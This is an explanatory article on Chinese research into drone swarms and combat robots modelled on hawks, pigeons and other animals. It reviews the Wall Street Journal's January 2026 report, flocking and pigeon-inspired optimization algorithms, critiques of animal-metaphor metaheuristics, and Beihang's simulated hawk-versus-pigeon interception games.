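# China's research on drone swarms and combat robots modelled on animals, as reported by the Wall Street Journal in January 2026

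## What did the Wall Street Journal report?

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal, an American newspaper, reported on Chinese research that uses hawks, pigeons, coyotes and other animals as models for drones and combat robots. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one person can direct the group instead of piloting each aircraft. Armies want swarms because many cheap aircraft arriving together can exhaust an air defence designed for a few expensive ones. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have studied swarms for years, and Chinese engineers have looked at how animals hunt, flee and flock for rules they can use.

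### The article, its date and its sources

Josh Chin's article appeared online as "China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes". Its subheading, reproduced in an entry of the same title on the news aggregator Ground News, referred to "swarming drones that can pick off prey" and robots that can chase down enemies. The print version ran on the front page on January 26 under the headline "China Plots AI-Driven Military", according to Brane Space's *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length.

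Other pages date the article January 24, 25 or 26. *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives January 24. So does *China Studies Fellow Sunny Cheung Interview for Wall Street Journal* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The Journal interviewed both Cheung and CSET researcher Sam Bresnick. An entry in an OECD database gives January 25, and a Hoover Institution reading list gives January 26. January 24 was a Saturday and the Journal prints no Sunday edition, so the article most likely appeared online on Saturday the 24th and in print on Monday the 26th.

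Chin drew on patent filings, government tenders and university research papers, according to BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, as well as state media reports and interviews with outside experts. These materials support different conclusions, since a patent filing describes what an applicant hopes to protect and a tender lists what an army would like to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 report from CSET, covers thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

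Some of the requests the Journal found there could fairly be called a "wish list". Brane Space mentions a plan to project AI-made fake videos onto buildings with lasers, and another for an unmanned vehicle that would burst eardrums with sound at 400 decibels. An ordinary sound wave in air can't exceed about 194 decibels, so the 400 figure is wrong, either in the tender or in the retelling. Bresnick described the thinking behind such requests as "can some company deliver this kind of thing", and then producing it at scale.

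### The main claims

The article sits behind a paywall, and the fullest open account of it is Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, a summary on a Latvian news portal. Together with Brane Space and BGR, it gives these as the central claims:

- Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as hawks choose prey, and trained attacking drones to evade them in the manner of pigeons. In a five-against-five contest the hawks destroyed all the pigeons in 5.3 seconds. The work earned a patent in April 2024.
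- Other Chinese researchers have adjusted algorithms to follow the behaviour of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales. Haibin Duan, the Beihang professor who led the hawk and pigeon project, told a drone conference in Beijing in July 2025 that researchers were also trying to imitate the eyes of eagles and fruit flies, to improve how drones see.
- Since the start of 2022, Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities have published at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence, meaning methods in which many simple agents following local rules produce useful group behaviour. The American figure is about 60.
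- China paraded "robot wolves", armed four-legged robots, in September 2025. Their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media that it was looking for ways to combine the packs with swarms in the air.
- Chinese factories can already make a million or more drones a year, an advantage that better software would let the PLA exploit.

Some readers overlooked Chin's caveats. In a passage that Brane Space quotes, he described militaries' actual use of self-teaching AI as "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy". Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main challenge is to make the algorithms work on real drones in realistic combat. Another difficulty, according to Brane Space's account of the article, is that current swarms depend almost entirely on radio links between the drones, which an enemy can disrupt.

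Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation spoke of a "growing consensus" in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people at concrete tactical missions. His comment is evidence of what Chinese officers and scholars believe, while Bradley was talking about whether the machines work, so their views differ but don't contradict each other.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

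People have piloted most of the drones used in recent wars. If ten pilots fly ten drones at one target, watching one another's video and timing their attacks by hand, only the pilots are coordinating. Drones in a light show need hardly any piloting, but they don't coordinate in flight either. A computer plans every path before take-off, and each drone then follows its own timetable using satellite positioning. If one drops out, it leaves a gap in the picture because the others aren't programmed to detect the loss.

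A Chinese expert told Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, that swarm drones are decentralised. Each can communicate with the rest, share information in real time and adapt to new situations without an operator steering it directly. The expert said the drones in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Iran conflicts were mostly under remote control, and that intelligent technology was not yet prominent in them.

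Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes an American experiment in which one operator directed 130 robots of six types. The robots were commercial models or built from off-the-shelf parts, and each cost about $2,000. They reported their positions to one another and used that information to adjust their flight paths and avoid collisions. The operator chose what the group should do but did not pilot any of the robots. The swarm relies heavily on radio, because if the messages stop, each robot has only what it can sense itself.

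A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm, although sellers often call it one. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, contractors who call any group of their products a "swarm" have "robbed that concept of meaning". Chinese officers have made a similar distinction. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) recounts that when state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones in 2021, an air force professor called the test an important step toward a "true swarm".

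### The PLA, Beihang and the Seven Sons

The PLA comprises China's army, navy, air force and missile force, along with their academies and research institutes, and it answers to the Communist Party. Beihang is a civilian university that specialises in aerospace and is not part of the PLA. Under its earlier name, the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, it began developing a remotely controlled target aircraft and a high-altitude reconnaissance drone in the early 1960s, according to Ditter, whose study comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Ditter nonetheless considers China a latecomer to autonomous drones, and to swarms in particular, with rapid development only from 2021.

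Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a nickname for seven universities with close ties to the military and the defence industry. The other six are:

- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
- Northwestern Polytechnical University
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology

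The seven are behind much of the recent surge in military patents, according to the Journal, as cited in *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* (Curry, 2026), an article for the technology site eWeek.

These universities have ties to the PLA, but a paper from one of them is not necessarily part of a PLA programme. Their staff publish in open journals, compete for academic credit and file patents that may never become products. Ditter cites a 2022 Chinese journal article that named the main organisations in swarm research, three of which are military institutions: the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the Air Force Engineering University. The universities' ties to the PLA do not show how much of their work reaches its units.

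### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide history by "form of war", meaning the main technical character of an age's weapons. Mechanised war came first, then "informatized" war, in which networks and data decide the outcome. Ditter writes that PLA analysts have concluded that the world is now moving into a third form, "intelligentized warfare", in which AI and unmanned systems play a central part. The analysts are still debating which weapons and doctrine it requires.

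Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies described the expected division of labour between people and machines in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), a Japanese-language study of how the PLA sees the military impact of AI. Unmanned machines would do most of the fighting at the front, while people would withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. AI and human commanders would complement each other in making decisions. The battlefield would also extend into virtual space, including the minds of enemy leaders and commanders, which may explain why a tender for fake videos appears alongside tenders for weapons.

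The Journal illustrated the idea with a passage that Chinese military theorists published in October 2024. The Chinese original is hard to trace, but Inbox.lv and The Trumpet's *China trains drones to fight like animals* reproduce the same English wording. The theorists predicted a style of war that would rely on algorithms and be fought mostly by unmanned systems, with "swarm operations as the primary mode of fighting". They also compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but which, many Chinese believe, other countries put to better military use.

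This is a forecast combined with a complaint, and it doesn't show what the PLA can field. The forecast does match official policy. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment", and in his report to the Communist Party's congress in 2022 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining the subject to sailors. The US Naval War College translated one part of it, Zhao and Su (2024), *Dominating the Battlefield*. In August 2026 China unveiled an AI system that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). That system is closer to the shared decision-making Iida describes than to robots fighting alone.

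### Four levels of evidence

Whether any of this works is a matter of evidence, and the evidence on swarms comes at four levels.

The first is simulation. Programmers write a virtual world, decide how fast the drones fly, how far they see and what counts as a kill, and let the contest run. The result can show that one rule beats another under those assumptions, but not the effect of anything the programmers left out, such as gusts, faulty sensors or an enemy with a new trick. Beihang's contest between hawks and pigeons was a simulation. Northwestern Polytechnical University also simulated a more recent swarm, which its designers say keeps hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. In May 2026 they reported a 100% kill rate in a leading Chinese aeronautics journal. That score could reflect a strong swarm or a weak simulated opponent, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news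 site, found the method interesting but advised heavy scepticism about the number.

Ditter describes flight tests by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, reported in 2020, that used a truck able to launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time and a helicopter that dropped more. The drones changed formation and practised surveillance and precision strikes. Flight tests expose drones to battery limits, weather and lost messages, and they are most useful when the organisers publish the failures as well as the successes.

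In a staged demonstration the machines are also real, but the exhibitor chooses the scene, the conditions and the footage. A typical example is China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), a video from the PLA's own news site of soldiers exercising with robot dogs and small drones. It comes with one sentence of text and gives no distances, failure rates or indication of how much the machines did without an operator. A demonstration can therefore prove less than a modest flight test with published measurements, even though it looks more like war. A parade proves even less, because it shows little more than that the hardware exists.

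Combat is the fourth level, and the only one at which an enemy is trying to make the system fail. The Journal reported on AI-powered swarms entering the battlefield in Ukraine in an article that the University of Michigan (2025) lists under September 2, 2025. None of the accounts of the Journal's January 2026 article describes a Chinese swarm being used in combat.

### How the story changed in the retelling

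Ground News counted seven articles on the story, and more followed on blogs and in newsletters. Several made the research sound more advanced than it was. This may have begun with the Journal's own wording, because both Inbox.lv and Brane Space call the five-against-five contest a "test", which could mean either a simulation or a flight with real aircraft. The Trumpet, a religious magazine that links drone swarms to Bible prophecy, called it a simulation. BGR kept "test". In February, DroneXL (2026), drawing on BGR's version, wrote that the hawks had won "in controlled testing", which most people would take to mean drones in the air. A caption on the same page attributed the hawks' tactics to "the attack drones", although the hawks were defending in Beihang's contest.

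Accounts of the article also differ on the role of animals. Brane Space described the Chinese as "using actual hawks" to study how they select prey, whereas the accounts closest to the article describe software with rules based on hawk behaviour. Savvy Monk's newsletter *China Is Training Drones to Hunt Like Predators* said the borrowing was literal, not a metaphor. Curry presented coyotes as a model for hiding from stronger enemies, while Inbox.lv lists them only among the animals that inspired algorithms for cooperation. Curry also implied that two Chinese drone systems, Swarm I and Swarm II, already use the hawk and coyote rules, a connection no other account of the article makes.

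The account that goes furthest beyond the Journal's report is a summary marked as AI-generated, published on a public monitor of harm from AI run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The summary, in OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), states that swarms with minimal human oversight "are being actively tested and deployed". In the passage Brane Space quotes, the Journal presented minimal human input as the PLA's idea of what swarms could offer. The monitor classes the story as an "incident", its category for harm that has happened or is imminent, although it also states that some of the systems were still in development or procurement. None of the accounts mentions anyone hurt by these weapons.

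## How does animal behaviour become a rule for drones?

An engineer who says that a swarm behaves like pigeons could mean several things. The drones may follow a rule of motion taken from flocks, such as turning to match their neighbours. A planner may have worked out their routes with a search procedure that is named after an animal but doesn't steer the drones. Or the drones may copy a tactic or a division of roles from hunting and escape, as in Beihang's contest between hawks and pigeons.

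In most of this work, researchers choose an animal behaviour that looks useful from biologists' findings and write equations that produce something like it, rather than training a machine on recordings of animals. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review whose lead author works at the PLA's Army Engineering University, breaks the process into three steps: pick out the features of the behaviour, express them as mathematical rules, then turn the rules into an algorithm that drones can run. Its four standard models are the pigeon flock, whose hierarchy helps a formation hold together under interference; the wolf pack, for dividing up a task; the fish school, for closing gaps after losses; and the honeybee colony, for reassigning jobs.

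*Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) is an exception. It starts from the flight paths of a real flock and works backwards to the goal each bird seems to pursue, a technique called inverse optimal control. In the model, pigeon A leads, G and M follow A, and other birds follow them in turn, each retracing its leader's path after a delay. But this hierarchy is an assumption built into the model.

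Haibin Duan's group at Beihang has borrowed from animals in all three ways. In *Autonomous control for unmanned aerial vehicle swarms based on biological collective behaviors*, Duan and Li (2017) set out the general programme, which is to look for drone equivalents of the simple rules and local contact that give ants, bees, pigeons and fish robust group behaviour. A 2019 conference paper from the group reports flights by real quadrotors in an arrangement modelled on a pigeon flock.

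The group also copies animals' senses. Duan spoke about eagle and fruit-fly eyes in July 2025, and he had already worked on eagle vision for several years. *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review that Duan co-wrote, cites his 2020 paper on eagle-inspired vision for landing a drone and his 2021 paper on recognising small targets at sea. Eagles see fine detail at long range, and fruit flies detect motion quickly with tiny eyes and brains. Both abilities would help a small drone that can't carry a large camera or computer. Better sight could also make a swarm less dependent on radio, since a drone that sees its neighbours doesn't need a message to know where they are.

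### Rules of motion

The best-known flocking rules come from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, an American graphics researcher, wanted to show a flock on screen without drawing each bird's path by hand. He gave every simulated bird three rules:

- **Separation:** steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- **Alignment:** match the speed and direction of nearby birds.
- **Cohesion:** steer towards the average position of nearby birds.

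No bird leads the flock or has a plan for it. The rules often conflict, so the programmer gives each one a weight. The birds collide if separation has too little weight, and the flock breaks up if cohesion does.

In 1995 a group of physicists showed how little of this a flock needs in order to agree on a direction. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only alignment. Their particles are points that move at constant speed on a flat square. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a distance r, itself included, and adds a random error:

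θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's heading, t is the step number and ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading within the radius r. The error Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise.

In an example without noise, three agents, A, B and C, are in a row with 0.6 units between neighbours, and r is 1. A and C are each in range of B but not of each other. A, B and C have headings of 0, 40 and 80 degrees.

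- A averages 0 and 40, and turns to 20 degrees.
- B averages all three, and stays at 40.
- C averages 40 and 80, and turns to 60.

One step has cut the spread of headings from 80 degrees to 40. If the agents move only 0.03 units per step, as in most of the original simulations, the same neighbours stay in range and the next step cuts the spread to 20. A and C converge because each affects B's heading, which in turn affects the other's.

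The model averages the sines and cosines of the headings, because a plain average of 350 and 10 degrees would give 180, the opposite of the correct heading. The method fails if the headings cancel out, for instance when two agents fly in opposite directions. A *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* proposes some remedies, the simplest of which is to keep the old heading.

With many particles and little noise, all the particles end up moving in one direction that nobody set. Vicsek and colleagues estimated that, in a very large system with 0.4 particles per unit of area, order appears once the noise, η, falls below about 2.9 radians. Each particle can then still miss the average direction by up to 83 degrees either way. This tolerance appeals to engineers because it suggests that a group can hold a course even if its members have poor sensors. But Vicsek's particles have no size and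 can't collide, so the model explains how a group comes to share a direction, but not how it flies safely.

### Switching a flock between two forms of motion

Pigeons fly in a nearly straight line when they are far from home and circle when they are near the loft. In *Phase Transition Control of UAV Swarm Based on Bird-inspired Self-propelled Mechanism*, Duan, You and colleagues (2025) wanted one equation that would produce both kinds of flight in a drone swarm, and a way to switch between them by steering only some of the drones. Two of the four authors work at the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, part of the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC.

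The equation adds up three influences on each drone. A speed term accelerates a slow drone and brakes a fast one. A spacing term pulls drones together when they are more than 50 metres apart and pushes them apart when they are closer. The third term is an outside force that represents the attraction of the nest.

The team simulated 45 drones, which started from random positions and settled into a circle. After 200 seconds the team pushed 13 of them until the centre of the swarm was moving faster than 40 metres per second, then let go, and all 45 flew off in a straight line. At 400 seconds a push the other way slowed the centre to 10 metres per second, and the swarm went back to circling. The other 32 drones changed their motion without being pushed because the spacing term linked them to the 13.

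The paper describes a military use. An operator sets the enemy target as the "nest", and the swarm flies there and circles. If a few drones detect a threat and flee, the others follow. When the mission is over, the operator sets the launch point as the nest, and the swarm returns.

The simulation is more realistic than Vicsek's, since it includes autopilot delays and limits on speed and turning. But every drone reacts to all 44 others, rather than only to its neighbours as in Vicsek's model. According to the paper, the circling motion is much harder to analyse if each drone knows only its neighbours. Each real drone would have to see the whole swarm or receive its positions over radio links that can be jammed. The settings are also demanding, since they imply a speed of about 45 metres per second around a circle a little over 30 metres in radius, with an acceleration roughly six times that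 of gravity.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Duan's team wrote every term of that equation and chose its numbers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs together, which is harder because each has to adapt to partners that are also changing. A common remedy is to train them with full information about the group and then have each one act on data from its own sensors.

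The 2026 review by He and colleagues describes three ways to combine this with animal rules.

The most cautious approach keeps the animal rule and uses machine learning only to set its numerical values. A program might learn when drones following Reynolds's rules should give more weight to separation. The swarm keeps the rule's robustness, but training becomes unstable when the swarm is large.

Another approach is to train a program using a score based on the animal behaviour. The designer might reward drones for staying together and penalise collisions, leaving the program to find its own rules. Such a swarm adapts better to new conditions, but its actions are hard to explain.

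In a hierarchical system, the top level plans the mission, the next assigns roles to groups and the lowest controls individual drones. This suits swarms with several types of aircraft and several jobs, though coordinating the levels remains difficult.

A swarm behaves less like the animal it is modelled on as it learns more for itself. If animal behaviour affects only the score used to train the drones, they may learn a tactic that no pigeon has ever used. According to the review, animal rules could still give the drones a starting strategy and set safety limits on what they may try.

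In Duan's switching flock, the team fixed the speeds at which the push starts and stops. A learning program could instead choose when and how hard to push. It would need data on how the flock is moving, and Duan's paper already has two suitable measures. One approaches 1 when the drones fly in parallel, the other when they circle. The review proposes feeding measures of this kind to a learning program, but lists the idea as future work, along with field tests.

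### Pigeon-inspired optimization

*Pigeon-inspired optimization* (Duan and Qiao, 2014) introduced the method of the same name (PIO) as a way to plan paths for flying robots. PIO is a metaheuristic, a general search procedure that looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. It has little to do with flocking. Each "pigeon" is a candidate answer rather than a drone. The answer might be a complete flight path written as a list of numbers, and that list is the pigeon's "position". A formula scores every candidate, perhaps for length and exposure to danger. The pigeons "fly" only inside the computer, and the drone is given the best-scoring path found.

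*Pigeon-Inspired Optimization (PIO) Algorithm*, a page on Duan's Beihang website, describes the analogy behind the algorithm. Pigeons navigate by the Earth's magnetic field and the sun when they are far from home. Closer in, they rely on landmarks, and birds that don't know the landmarks follow those that do. The algorithm has two corresponding stages.

In the map-and-compass stage, each pigeon moves towards the best position that any pigeon has found:

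v(t) = v(t − 1) · e^(−Rt) + rand · (g − x(t − 1))

x(t) = x(t − 1) + v(t)

Here x is the pigeon's position, v is its velocity and t is the round number. g is the best position found so far, and rand is a new random number between 0 and 1. R, the "map and compass factor", controls how fast the old velocity fades, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Suppose the algorithm has to search for the x that makes x² as small as possible, which is 0. One pigeon is at 6 with a velocity of −1, and the best pigeon is at 2. Let R be 0.2 and rand be 0.5. In the first round, e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the new velocity is −0.82 + 0.5 · (2 − 6) = −2.82. The pigeon moves from 6 to 3.18, and its score, x², falls from 36 to about 10.

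In the landmark stage, the algorithm discards the worse half of the pigeons and draws the others towards a weighted centre:

N(t) = N(t − 1) / 2

c(t) = Σ(x · w) / Σw

x(t) = x(t − 1) + rand · (c(t) − x(t − 1))

N is the number of pigeons, c is the centre and w is the weight of each pigeon, which is larger for better positions. Σ means a sum over the remaining pigeons.

Say four pigeons are at 1, 2, −4 and 5. Their scores on x² are 1, 4, 16 and 25, so the pigeons at 1 and 2 survive. If each survivor's weight is one divided by its score, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the centre is (1 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.2. With rand at 0.5, the pigeon at 2 moves to 1.6.

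Some papers print a formula for the centre that also divides the weighted average by the number of pigeons. One is *Swarm Maneuver Decision Method Based on Learning-Aided Evolutionary Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Beihang study of simulated air combat. Another is *Fault Detection of Wind Turbine Gearboxes Based on IBOA-ERF*, which borrows the landmark stage to improve an algorithm named after butterflies. With two pigeons, the extra division moves the centre from 1.2 to 0.6, which looks like progress only because the answer is 0. If the whole problem is shifted ten units, so that the task is to minimise (x − 10)² and the survivors are at 11 and 12, the weighted average is 11.2, but the printed formula gives 5.6, far from the answer. The extra division may be a misprint that was never in the software. If it was in the software, it would make the algorithm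 look better than it is on any test whose answer is 0.

### Do the animal names hide older methods?

Particle swarm optimization, which dates from 1995, also moves candidate answers around a space. *Enhancing Population-based Search with Active Inference* (2024) gives its velocity rule:

v(t + 1) = w · v(t) + c₁r₁ · (p − x(t)) + c₂r₂ · (g − x(t))

In this formula, w is a fixed weight on the old velocity, p is the best position this particle has found and g is the best the swarm has found. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. PIO's map-and-compass stage is the same formula without the pull towards p, with c₂ set to 1 and w shrinking over time. The magnetic field and the sun add nothing to the mathematics. The landmark stage does change the procedure, but a reader could understand it as "drop the worse half and move towards the weighted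 average".

Sörensen (2013) attacked this kind of relabelling in *Metaheuristics*. His main example was harmony search, an algorithm described in the language of jazz, in which a "harmony" is a solution and a "note" is one of its numbers. Dennis Weyland had shown in 2010 that harmony search was a special case of a method almost 30 years older. Zong Woo Geem, who invented harmony search, replied that he had looked for the older method on Wikipedia and couldn't find it. Sörensen also reviewed the design of water pipe networks, where researchers had applied methods ranging from genetic algorithms to algorithms modelled on leaping frogs. None of them did better than a simple procedure that takes one paragraph to explain.

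Such algorithms have kept appearing, and in *Beyond metaphors*, a 2026 commentary, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo count more than 500. They find one of these, the grey wolf optimizer, remarkably similar to particle swarm optimization. They do not name PIO, but it has also led to new versions, and the 2024 review that Duan co-wrote cites "predator-prey", "adaptive fission" and "opposition-based" ones. The critics accept that biology can be a source of new ideas. Marco Dorigo himself invented ant colony optimization, and the commentary credits it with introducing a new idea, as evolutionary algorithms did before it.

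Defenders of new animal-inspired search methods often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, as *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019) notes. According to the theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Defenders conclude that no existing method can be best at everything, so there should be room for new ones. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that many researchers misunderstand the theorem. Most of the problems in that average have no pattern, unlike the ones engineers face. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a method based on a new animal to outperform existing ones.

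Yang offers a better defence in *Free lunch or no free lunch*, which suggests that some methods may have a real advantage on certain types of problem. For that to help PIO, its users would have to identify the type of problem and explain why the method suits it. Sun and colleagues make a practical argument of this kind for air combat. They write that hand-written expert systems can't cover every situation, and that deep neural networks need so much training and computing power that they rarely leave the laboratory. Animal-inspired searches, they argue, are simple to program, and PIO settles on an answer quickly. Speed does matter in a dogfight, but particle swarm optimization is just as simple, so this is an argument for quick searches in general.

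Poor testing makes the dispute hard to settle. Many standard test problems have their answer at the centre of the search area, often at zero, and some algorithms drift there whatever the problem. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) found this bias in 47 of 90 methods. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues want computers to design the algorithms instead, partly with the help of language models, but that won't remove the bias by itself. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026) found it in algorithms that language models had written. One algorithm had the bias because its speed limit of 5, exactly half the width of the search area, could land a particle on the centre. Lowering the limit to 4.7 removed the bias.

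A fair comparison would first move the correct answer away from the centre of the search range, as *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) recommends. Every method should get the same computing time and effort in adjusting its settings, and the rivals should include the best current methods as well as others modelled on animals. Since these searches rely on chance, researchers need to run each one many times and report the spread of results. They should also take the algorithm apart to see which parts matter, as Sörensen recommends. For drones, the time limit should be the one the onboard computer would face in flight.

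Sun and colleagues report an average win rate 36.7% higher than that of similar algorithms in simulated air combat. Their method uses pigeon-inspired optimization (PIO) to choose from a library of 21 manoeuvres, and adds a neural network that learns from moves that improved earlier candidates. The gain could come from the network rather than the pigeon equations, especially since they concede that earlier changes to PIO struggled to improve on it substantially. A direct test would replace the pigeon equations with plain particle swarm optimization, keep the network, manoeuvres and computing time the same, and check whether the win rate fell.

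## How does Beihang's hawk-versus-pigeon simulation work?

Haibin Duan's group at Beihang has published several simulated contests between hawks and pigeons since 2021. The central one is a target-attacker-defender game, in which attackers try to reach a target and defenders try to intercept them first. The defenders hunt by rules modelled on hawks, and the attackers fly like pigeons returning to their loft. Both birds are represented only by equations, and the loft represents the target.

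### Hawks first, then pigeons

The group started with hawks alone and used real aircraft. In *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat*, Duan, Huo and Fan (2018) modelled their drones on Harris's hawk, a bird of prey that hunts in groups. They matched the behaviour of a hunting group to the tasks of drones intercepting an intruder, then steered each drone with a vector field.

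A vector field puts an arrow at every point in space, and a drone flies in the direction of the arrow at its position. Duan's team chose the arrows using a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, so that a measure of the drone's distance from its intended path keeps shrinking. The drone flies at constant speed and ends up on the path wherever it starts.

The team flew the system outdoors and reported that it was feasible and effective. These flights are the best evidence that some of this research runs on real drones, but they are weaker evidence about combat. The paper's abstract omits the number of drones, the number of misses and whether the enemy was a real aircraft. A drone can also follow its arrows perfectly and still lose to an opponent that the path didn't allow for. Fan Yanming, one of the three authors, works at the Shenyang aircraft design institute and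 later co-wrote the paper on the flock that switches between circling and straight flight.

Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, a patent application published in January 2021 as CN112269396A, models pigeons as well as hawks. In its example, a red team and a blue team have 50 drones each. Blue searches for red's only base and tries to strike it, while red tries to intercept. The inventors, including Duan, ran the contest in MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical work, on a modest computer with an Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory.

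In the application, one part of the software moves the drones, and the other uses game theory to choose each side's strategy. The second part fills in a payoff matrix, a table of how well each option does against each of the enemy's options, and then calculates a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among the options at random with fixed probabilities.

### Why choose at random?

An invented table shows why. The defenders can choose A or B, the attackers can choose X or Y, and each cell gives the defenders' chance of intercepting.

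| | Attackers choose X | Attackers choose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders choose A | 90% | 30% |
| Defenders choose B | 50% | 70% |

Defenders who always choose A will soon meet attackers who always choose Y, and their chance falls to 30%. If they always choose B, they can count on 50%. They can do better than either by mixing the two. Let p be the probability that they choose A. Their chance of intercepting is then:

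Against X: 90p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 40p

Against Y: 30p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 40p

The attackers will pick whichever result is lower, so the defenders do best when the two are equal. That happens when 50 + 40p = 70 − 40p, which gives p = 1/4. Defenders who choose A a quarter of the time and B the rest intercept 60% of the time, whatever the attackers do. By the same calculation, attackers who choose X half the time hold the defenders to 60%. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own probabilities, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

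The 60% guarantee holds only if the table lists every option the attackers have. Suppose the designers overlooked an option, Z, which A stops 40% of the time and B only 20%. Defenders who keep to their mixture then intercept Z 25% of the time, even though they calculated the mixture correctly for the options in the table.

Real tables are also far too big to write out, since there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to pair 50 hunters with 50 targets, one to one. In May 2021 Beihang published a companion application, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method*, that assigns targets with a version of pigeon-inspired optimization, the search procedure from Duan's group. The new version adds "competitive learning", which usually means comparing candidate answers in pairs and moving the worse one towards the better. By 2022 the designers reported that the method beat four other metaheuristics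 at finding mixed strategies. They had also added a rule, modelled on hawks, that sorts drones into subgroups to reduce the number of pairings to consider.

### The 2023 model

At least one simulation reversed the birds' roles. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, December 2022) presented a simulation in which attackers behaved like hunting hawks and defenders like pigeons protecting themselves from a predator. It used a "situation function", a formula that rates the two sides' positions, to determine which drones should attack and which should defend.

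A year later, *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), by Ruan, Sun and colleagues, with Duan as the last author, made the hawks the defenders and modelled their rules for attack and pursuit on a hawk's hunt. The attackers move like a flock of homing pigeons. Because a homing flock has one destination, it is easier to predict than an attacker that could choose among several targets or turn back and try again later.

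The simulated drones are more realistic than those in many such models, which often treat a drone as a point that can accelerate immediately in any direction. A real aircraft has to roll or pitch first, so Ruan and colleagues use a model with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. A converter turns simple acceleration commands into ones such an aircraft could carry out. Each drone also makes its own decisions. They argue that this lets the method work for large swarms, because no central computer has to plan for every drone.

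They then ask where the defenders must start to intercept in time. This set of starting positions is the "victory zone". The idea is easiest to see with one defender and one attacker, leaving out the birds.

If an attacker starts 10 units from its target and flies straight at it at 1 unit per second, it will arrive after 10 seconds. A defender with the same speed wins from anywhere within 10 units of the target, since at worst it can fly there and wait. Often it can intercept the attacker much earlier. If the defender starts 3 units to one side of the attacker's path, level with the point 4 units from the target, it can meet the attacker 6.25 units from the target. Both get there after 3.75 seconds, because the attacker flies 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 units and the defender flies √(2.25² + 3²) = 3.75 units.

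All starting positions with the same interception time form a curve called an isochrone, like a line on a map that joins places an hour's drive from a city. Ruan and colleagues use isochrones to draw their victory zone.

The zone changes with the attacker's speed. If the attacker flies twice as fast, it arrives after 5 seconds, and the zone shrinks from a circle with a radius of 10 units around the target to the shape of an ice-cream cone. The scoop is a circle with a radius of 5 units around the target, and the tip is at the attacker. A defender in the narrow part can still cut across the attacker's path, but one that starts 8 units behind the target can't intercept the attacker, whatever tactics it uses.

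Attackers that can turn make the geometry harder. The usual approach is to find the points that each drone could reach before its opponent. If the drones are equally fast, the boundary between these two regions is a flat plane halfway between them, and the attacker can't be first to reach a target on the defender's side. The boundary is curved when their speeds differ. *Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs based on exponentially averaged momentum pigeon-inspired optimization*, a paper in Beihang's journal, derives the equation of this surface in three dimensions, then searches for the best point for the drones to aim at.

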